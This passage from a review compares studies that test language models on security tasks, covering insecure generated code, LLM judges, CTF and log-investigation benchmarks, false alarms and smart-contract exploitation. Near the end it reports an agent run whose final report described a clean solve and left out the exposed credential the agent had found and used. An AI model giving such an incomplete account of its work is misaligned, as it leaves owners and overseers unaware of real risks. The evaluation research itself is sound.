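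The gap with human files remains after the correction. Without the prompts for insecure settings, every configuration had at least 2.4 times the density in the human files under either set of labels. Even prompts for protective settings led to more findings than the human files had, perhaps because a prompt for one such setting leaves out the others that a scanner checks.

Labelling the prompts required judgement. Shaw and Chauhan agreed on 75 of the 100 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.58). They mostly disagreed about complex tasks that asked for both, such as private connections behind a public entry point.

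The first version described the prompts incorrectly, though all its numbers were correct. No automated check covered that description. Chauhan could find the mistake only because Shaw had published the prompts and generated files as well as the final tables.

### Reasoning modes

Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three modes: normally, with an added instruction to think step by step, and with Anthropic's extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it answers. The prompts were otherwise the same, so the problem with them matters less when comparing the modes.

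On simple tasks, extended thinking lowered vulnerability density by 13.2% compared with the normal mode. The instruction to think step by step lowered it by only 1.3%, which could easily be chance. Complex tasks showed a similar pattern, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

The evidence that extended thinking helps is modest. Extended thinking requires a higher temperature than the other modes used, so it may not be the only cause of the improvement. When Shaw compared all pairs of configurations and corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between the three Claude modes remained significant. The model also did little extra thinking, with a median of 29 reasoning tokens on simple tasks and 151 on complex ones. Tasks that made it reason for longer might show a larger effect or no effect.

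### How a model judge compared with three engineers

Shaw also had a language model review the benchmark's scenarios and compared its ratings with those of three cloud-security engineers, who worked independently on a sample of the scenarios. The table shows agreement as kappa values, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Question about the scenario | Agreement among the engineers | Agreement between the judge and the engineers' consensus |
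|---|---|---|
| Is it plausible in the real world? | 0.391 | 0.795 |
| Does it contain invented details? | 0.266 | 0.640 |
| Is the architecture coherent? | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Is it relevant as a security test? | 0.059 | 0.489 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the judge's figures for the three rated questions include partial credit for near misses. Within the second column, the judge did well on plausibility and invented details but poorly on architecture, where it gave the same rating as the engineers only 27.8% of the time. Judges have also done well on factual questions in other evaluations, such as whether an exploit in ExploitGym had used the supplied vulnerability.

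The engineers barely agreed on whether a scenario tested a meaningful security decision. Their consensus is therefore a weak standard, and the judge's figure of 0.489 provides little evidence about whether its ratings were right. More precise instructions might have helped the engineers agree, and Shaw recommends clearer rating scales.

These results concern reviews of short task descriptions, and a judge might do better or worse on a full threat model. They are still a reason to check a judge separately on each question it has to answer, because a single average would have hidden the poor result on architecture, the question closest to design-level skill.

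### Three ways of testing the same web backends

Khan (2026), in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, a master's thesis from February 2026, shows what scanners can miss. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 75 backends, the server-side parts of web applications, for five common tasks. Khan tested them in three ways:

- Static scanners read the code of all 75 without running it.
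- A dynamic scanner sent unusual requests to the running backends.
- Khan attacked 30 of the backends by hand, choosing those with the best and worst vulnerability scores for each task.

The static scanners flagged 61 of the 75 backends, but 34% of their alerts were false. Most of the 107 confirmed findings were configuration problems, such as passwords written into the code or a service that accepted connections from too many places. The dynamic scanner produced 161 findings, many of them crashes on unexpected input. Khan found 45 flaws by hand in 22 of the 30 backends (73%), but that rate may not hold for all such backends because of how Khan chose the sample.

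| Task | Static findings | Dynamic findings | Manual findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 12 | 47 | 11 |
| Access by user role | 52 | 16 | 14 |
| File upload | 21 | 29 | 7 |
| Payments | 11 | 41 | 7 |
| Automated messages between services | 11 | 28 | 6 |

Which task appears riskiest therefore depends on the method. Access by user role appears riskiest in the static scans and safest in the dynamic scan. The dynamic count is misleadingly low because only an administrator could create accounts in these backends, so the scanner could not log in and never tested the protected parts.

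Several flaws that Khan found by hand came from the order of operations. One backend processed an entire request before checking who had sent it, so a stranger could overload the service. Another checked whether an order had been paid but did not lock the record, so simultaneous requests could charge the customer twice. Each step was reasonable by itself, so a scanner that looks for known bad patterns has little to detect.

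Other flaws were in the connections between parts. In one backend, new users could choose their own role, including administrator, because the public registration form shared a data structure with the internal user record. In another, users could make the server contact internal systems they should not have been able to reach, which is a trust-boundary failure and an example of the confused deputy problem.

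Scanner scores can still be useful for comparing models. DeepSeek V3.2 had the most findings and Gemini 2.5 Pro the fewest under all three methods. But DeepSeek also wrote more code, averaging 7.6 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) per backend, compared with Gemini's 4.2. The dynamic scanner found slightly fewer problems per endpoint in DeepSeek's backends than in Gemini's, about 0.35 compared with 0.41. A ranking by total findings may therefore partly reflect how much code each model wrote.

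A score based only on scanners measures how often a model breaks the rules those scanners contain. This is useful if the rules cover common and serious mistakes, and a scanner can check thousands of files with little effort. However, a system with zero findings may still be unsafe. Closing the image service's public storage would improve its score, but removing the check on who owns each picture would probably leave the score unchanged.

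## Studies that compare several kinds of security task

A model that scores well on CTF challenges may not be good at reviewing a design. Comparing separate studies rarely shows whether it is, because they seldom test the same models. Since late 2025, several groups have given the same models more than one kind of security task. But most of them also changed the scoring, tools or prompts between tasks, and any of these changes can produce a gap in scores that looks like a difference in ability.

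### Security knowledge and practical skill

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) combines existing and new tests into a collection of more than 10,000 items. Most are multiple-choice security questions, including those in the quizzes SecEval and CyberMetric. The rest include CTF challenges, ten small cyber ranges and matches in which two AI teams attack each other. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the tested models, alias0 and alias1. They tested four models on both the quizzes and Cybench.

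| Model | SecEval | CyberMetric | Cybench | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% | Not reported |

All four models scored within two points of each other on CyberMetric, but alias1 solved about three times as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-32B. The best model on SecEval, alias0, solved fewer than half as many Cybench challenges as alias1. Scores on the two quizzes didn't predict which of these models could carry out an attack, though four models are a small sample.

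The paper's main contrast is between scores of about 70% or more on knowledge tests and "success" of 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence matches. In these 20-minute matches, each team defends a vulnerable service while attacking the other team's copy. This contrast is weaker evidence than the match records, because the 20% to 40% is the share of matches won, and two teams cannot both win. GPT-5 won four matches against alias1, tied four and lost two. Even two excellent teams that played each other would average at most 50%. The match records show few successful attacks and services that often broke or went down.

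Models did not always score lower on longer attacks either. GPT-5 completed 60% of the cyber range challenges but only 28% of Cybench, probably because many of the ranges were easier. The agent setup also differed. These results are for models from 2025, before Cybench was saturated, and they depended on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46% on Cybench in this study, while Anthropic later reported 60% for the same model.

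### Recall, threat modelling and secure design

Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (December 2025) compared a wider range of tasks in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that ranks learning goals from remembering facts to creating something new. They tested five small or inexpensive models released in 2024 and 2025, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

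The models answered 266 multiple-choice questions for the lowest level. For the middle levels, they answered course questions and had to identify, explain and fix vulnerabilities in 100 code samples. They wrote threat models of 26 web applications for the second-highest level, "evaluate", and completed five project assignments from a graduate course for the highest, "create". The table gives results at the lower of two temperature settings, except for GPT-5 mini, which allowed only one.

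| Model | Questions from online courses | Threat models, out of 100 | Average project mark, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 92.8 | 8.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 81.0 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 68.6 | 8.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 79% | 67.0 | 5.65 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 77% | 48.6 | 5.50 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the models do well on recall but much worse on evaluation and design. This fits the two small open models, Llama and Qwen, but not GPT-5 mini, whose threat-modelling mark is higher than its quiz score. The three columns also use different scales, so a drop from 88% to 68.6 out of 100 is hard to interpret. Comparing models with each other is more useful. For example, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost level on the quiz but 12 points apart on threat models.

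Even that gap is unreliable. At the higher temperature setting, Gemini's threat-modelling mark rose from 68.6 to 87.4, which put it ahead of GPT-4o mini. The researchers also limited the length of every model's answers except GPT-5 mini's, which could have given that model a considerable advantage in a long report with seven graded parts.

The marking scheme allowed high marks without a thorough analysis. Identifying threats is worth 30 points, and a model can earn all 30 by listing five distinct threats, each with the right STRIDE category, the assets affected, a remedy and other details. GPT-5 mini averaged 29.8 points on this part. The scheme rewards complete documentation, but unlike ACSE-Eval, it doesn't try to measure what share of an application's weaknesses the model found.

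Siddiq and colleagues found 51 recurring misconceptions in the models' wrong answers, including misunderstandings of trust boundaries. When asked to fix a missing ownership check like the one in the image service, models sometimes changed the type of web request but still didn't check who owned the data. A model can therefore recognise the name of this weakness without understanding what causes it.

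### Attacking a target and investigating an attack

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared offensive and defensive skill, using much stronger models and the same basic agent for both. The offensive test was Cybench. The defensive test was BOTS v1, a set of 31 questions about recorded activity from two attacks on a fictional company. The agent searches the company's logs and can look up a limited amount of outside information. It earns points for correct answers, minus a penalty for hints.

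| Model | Cybench | BOTS v1 | BOTS v1 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 88.4% | 14.6% |

Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, so the score doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, then scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs, but a jump this large shows how easily the effects of a company's safety policy can be mistaken for a lack of skill.

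Across ten models, the rank correlation between Cybench scores and defensive scores is about 0.74, so skill at one task predicts skill at the other to some extent. The ten exclude the GPT-5.6 models and Fable, because of refusals, and two models that had a lower spending limit on Cybench. Most of the correlation comes from three weak models that did worst on both tasks. Among the seven that passed more than 70% of Cybench, it is only about 0.24. An organisation choosing among strong models would therefore learn little about their defensive skill from their CTF scores.

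The defensive scores also have problems. BOTS v1 is a public dataset from 2017, and GPT-5.5 earned more than half the points without seeing any logs, which suggests that it had learned some of the answers in training. The 92.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra is better evidence of investigative skill, because that model scored only 18.4% without tools. All three GPT-5.6 models also lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1 between the first and second runs, about as much as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

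Spending more helped some models more with attacks than with investigations. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the limit from $0.80 per attempt to the full budget, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on Cybench and 2.6 on BOTS v1. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 10.3 points on Cybench and none on BOTS v1. They infer that investigation depends more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of reasoning. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on Cybench and 6.9 on BOTS v1. Claude Opus 4.8 also had little room to improve on BOTS v1 because it had already scored 91.3% under the lower limit.

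Investigating an attack is defensive work, but it isn't a design-level task, because the attack has already happened and each question has a definite answer. A model that can find an intruder's address in a log may not be able to predict which connection the intruder would use.

### Vulnerabilities and false alarms

In May 2026, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* compared models on two tasks where it matters whether a reported vulnerability is real. In the white-box task, a model read source code and decided whether it was vulnerable. In the black-box task, an agent tested five running web applications without seeing their code. The applications had 118 known vulnerabilities in total. The paper recommends specialised security models, which the researchers' company, SuperIntel, makes.

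Six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, found 74% to 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of 150 white-box samples, but also flagged 15% to 46% of the safe samples as vulnerable. SuperIntel's own defensive model had the lowest false-positive rate, 9.7%, but found fewer vulnerabilities than four of the six general models.

The black-box results show how much depends on the instructions. These runs used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

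| What the agent received | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| A simple prompt | 17 of 118 (14%) |
| The same, with a browser and security-testing tools | 36 of 118 (31%) |
| These tools and a testing procedure for each type of weakness | 83 of 118 (70%) |

The totals are sums of the paper's counts for each application. The abstract gives lower figures for the first two rows, 4% to 8% and 10% to 19%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either set of figures, the procedures helped more than the tools did. But SuperIntel built both the procedures and the applications, so the procedures may suit these applications unusually well.

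Gemini 3.1 Pro found 90% of the vulnerabilities in the white-box samples, with a precision of 78%. It found 41% of those in the applications, with a precision of 52%, even with the procedures. The targets were different, so these results don't show that reading code is a separate skill from testing a running system. The model has little to search in a short code sample, but in an application it has to work out which of dozens of addresses to test.

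In September 2026, AWS's *The state of AI for security* reported results for 12 models on Amazon's own Deception Benchmark. The models had to classify code as vulnerable or safe in a single answer, without tools. With a direct prompt, they missed at most 5.2% of the real vulnerabilities but flagged 41.5% to 99.0% of the safe code. Precision ranged from 52% to 71%, with most models in the mid-50s. About half of the samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have a precision of about 50%.

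Precision would fall further if vulnerable code were rarer. If Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 1,000 pieces of code, 100 of them vulnerable, with the same error rates as in Amazon's test, it would flag 99 of the vulnerable pieces and about 770 of the safe ones, for a precision of about 11%. Its error rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because Amazon removed samples that models classified easily. The same model flagged 36% of the safe samples in the SuperIntel test, compared with 85.5% in Amazon's, so a false-positive rate measured on one set of samples can't be applied to another.

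The prompt also had a large effect. When the prompt asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the code, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate fell from 81.0% to 10.1%, but the share of real vulnerabilities it missed rose from 1.5% to 33.6%. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 77.7%, so the new prompt made the model better at telling safe code from vulnerable code as well as more cautious about reporting vulnerabilities. No model kept both error rates below 10% with either prompt.

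One part of the Deception Benchmark is close to a design-level task. In 2,707 samples, the code looks vulnerable, but whether an attacker can exploit it depends on the surrounding system. For example, a network rule might block the necessary connection, or a permission limit might make the attack useless. AWS reports that models did worse on these samples, often flagging the code and ignoring the protection next to it, but gives no separate scores for them. A threat modeller who made this mistake would report many risks that the architecture already prevents.

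Amazon keeps the answer key private so that developers cannot train models on it, which means outside researchers cannot check it. Human reviewers found no errors in a random sample of 100 answers. Amazon's own model, Nova 2 Lite, did about as poorly as most of the others with the direct prompt, so there is no sign that the test favours it.

### Knowing a weakness and surveying a system

A model can identify the right weakness and still fail to exploit it. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar describes a 2026 audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery in which agents attacked 54 websites without source code or hints. The agents used Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four open models, including Kimi K3. Koyalwar read the logs of the failed runs by hand. In 46 of 54 failures, the agent had already attacked the right weakness. Only one failure occurred because the agent hadn't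 found the weakness.

Some of these failures were small slips. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it left one character in the wrong format. Another read the correct server address and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong address. A third named the vulnerability and the right technique three times in 40 turns, but tried something else each time.

These failures may have occurred because the models lacked the skill, or because they needed another attempt or a larger budget. Koyalwar tried to separate the two explanations, but two methods of measuring them disagreed by a factor of about five. The targets may also have made weaknesses seem easier to find than they usually are, because each website was built around an intended weakness and the models often recognised its type at once. Finding a weakness in a large company's system could be much harder.

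The opposite problem is that a model can exploit one weakness without looking for the others. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues this from professional testers' experience. At the 2026 BSides San Francisco contest, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated their work. The year before, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. The company still considers automated penetration testing a long way off, because a professional assessment requires searching a huge system for its many broken parts.

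Include Security also points out that a tester has to know what the owner intended. An apparently missing permission check may be deliberate because the data is public. Testers must also judge how serious each problem is and stay within the agreed scope. Include Security sells this kind of work and offers no measurements of how well models do it. Its account is good evidence of how the two jobs differ, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is for current models.

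One of Koyalwar's runs shows that an agent can capture the flag without reporting a serious problem. By its sixth turn, the agent had a working attack on the site's database. On the eleventh, it found an exposed credential and used that to get the flag instead. Its final report described a clean solve and didn't mention the credential. The run counts as a success, but the owner of a real site would not have learned that the credential was exposed. The ARTEMIS comparison of agents with professional testers suggests the same gap in coverage, though it used older models.

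ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a weakness it is told about. Measuring how well a model finds weaknesses across a system requires a different test, in which the system has several known weaknesses and evaluators count how many the model reports.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in the same code

EVMbench, published in February 2026, comes closest to testing both abilities on the same system. It uses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. In "detect" mode, an agent reviews the code and earns credit for each known vulnerability it reports. In "exploit" mode, it has to steal funds from a working copy. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in exploit mode and that agents did worse in detect mode, where they sometimes stopped after finding one issue.

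This supports the view that models are better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at detecting them, but the two scores cover different sets of vulnerabilities. The detect test has 120, while the exploit test has a curated set of 24 (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026). *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the paper that gives these counts, repeated the tests in March 2026 with more models and settings.

| Model | Detect | Exploit |
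|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 45.8% |

Detection scores did not predict exploitation scores across the 15 configurations that took both tests (the rank correlation is about −0.2). Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was last of 26 configurations at detection but tied for fourth of 15 at exploitation. Part of the reason is noise, because Peng and colleagues ran most configurations only once. GPT-5.2's score in exploit mode ranged from 16.7% at its medium reasoning setting to 37.5% at its lowest. The harness had a smaller effect, with an open-source harness changing detection scores by up to five percentage points compared with the model developers' own.

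Peng and colleagues also tested models on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. Here the models were better at detecting vulnerabilities than exploiting them, the reverse of the earlier result. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 vulnerabilities for which it received a grade. Five models made 110 exploitation attempts in total, each lasting up to six hours, and none made a profit. Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts the original EVMbench paper, which concluded that finding vulnerabilities is the main difficulty. Both papers could be right about their own tasks, since the real attacks required longer sequences of steps and only a net profit counted as success.

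Scoring also affects the comparison between detection and exploitation. In detect mode, as in ACSE-Eval, false alarms don't lower the score. The answer key may also be imperfect. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, warns that public data on security issues often include disputed and invalid findings. OpenAI acknowledges it can't reliably tell whether an extra issue is a false alarm or one the human auditors missed.

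BountyBench, from 2025, takes a similar approach to EVMbench but uses ordinary software. It includes 25 systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents have to detect a new vulnerability, exploit a specific one or repair it. Both benchmarks test whether agents can find flaws in code, but not whether they can judge an architecture, its trust boundaries and its settings.

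None of the studies discussed so far gives current models both an exploitation task and a design-level task on the same system. On Zero Energy, models attacked a network after specialists had reviewed its design, but no model had to write such a review. Siddiq and colleagues had language models write threat models of 26 web applications, taken from a benchmark that a security company built to test automated attacks, but the models did not attack the applications. If they had, the researchers could have checked, for each known vulnerability, whether a model predicted it, exploited it, did both or did neither.
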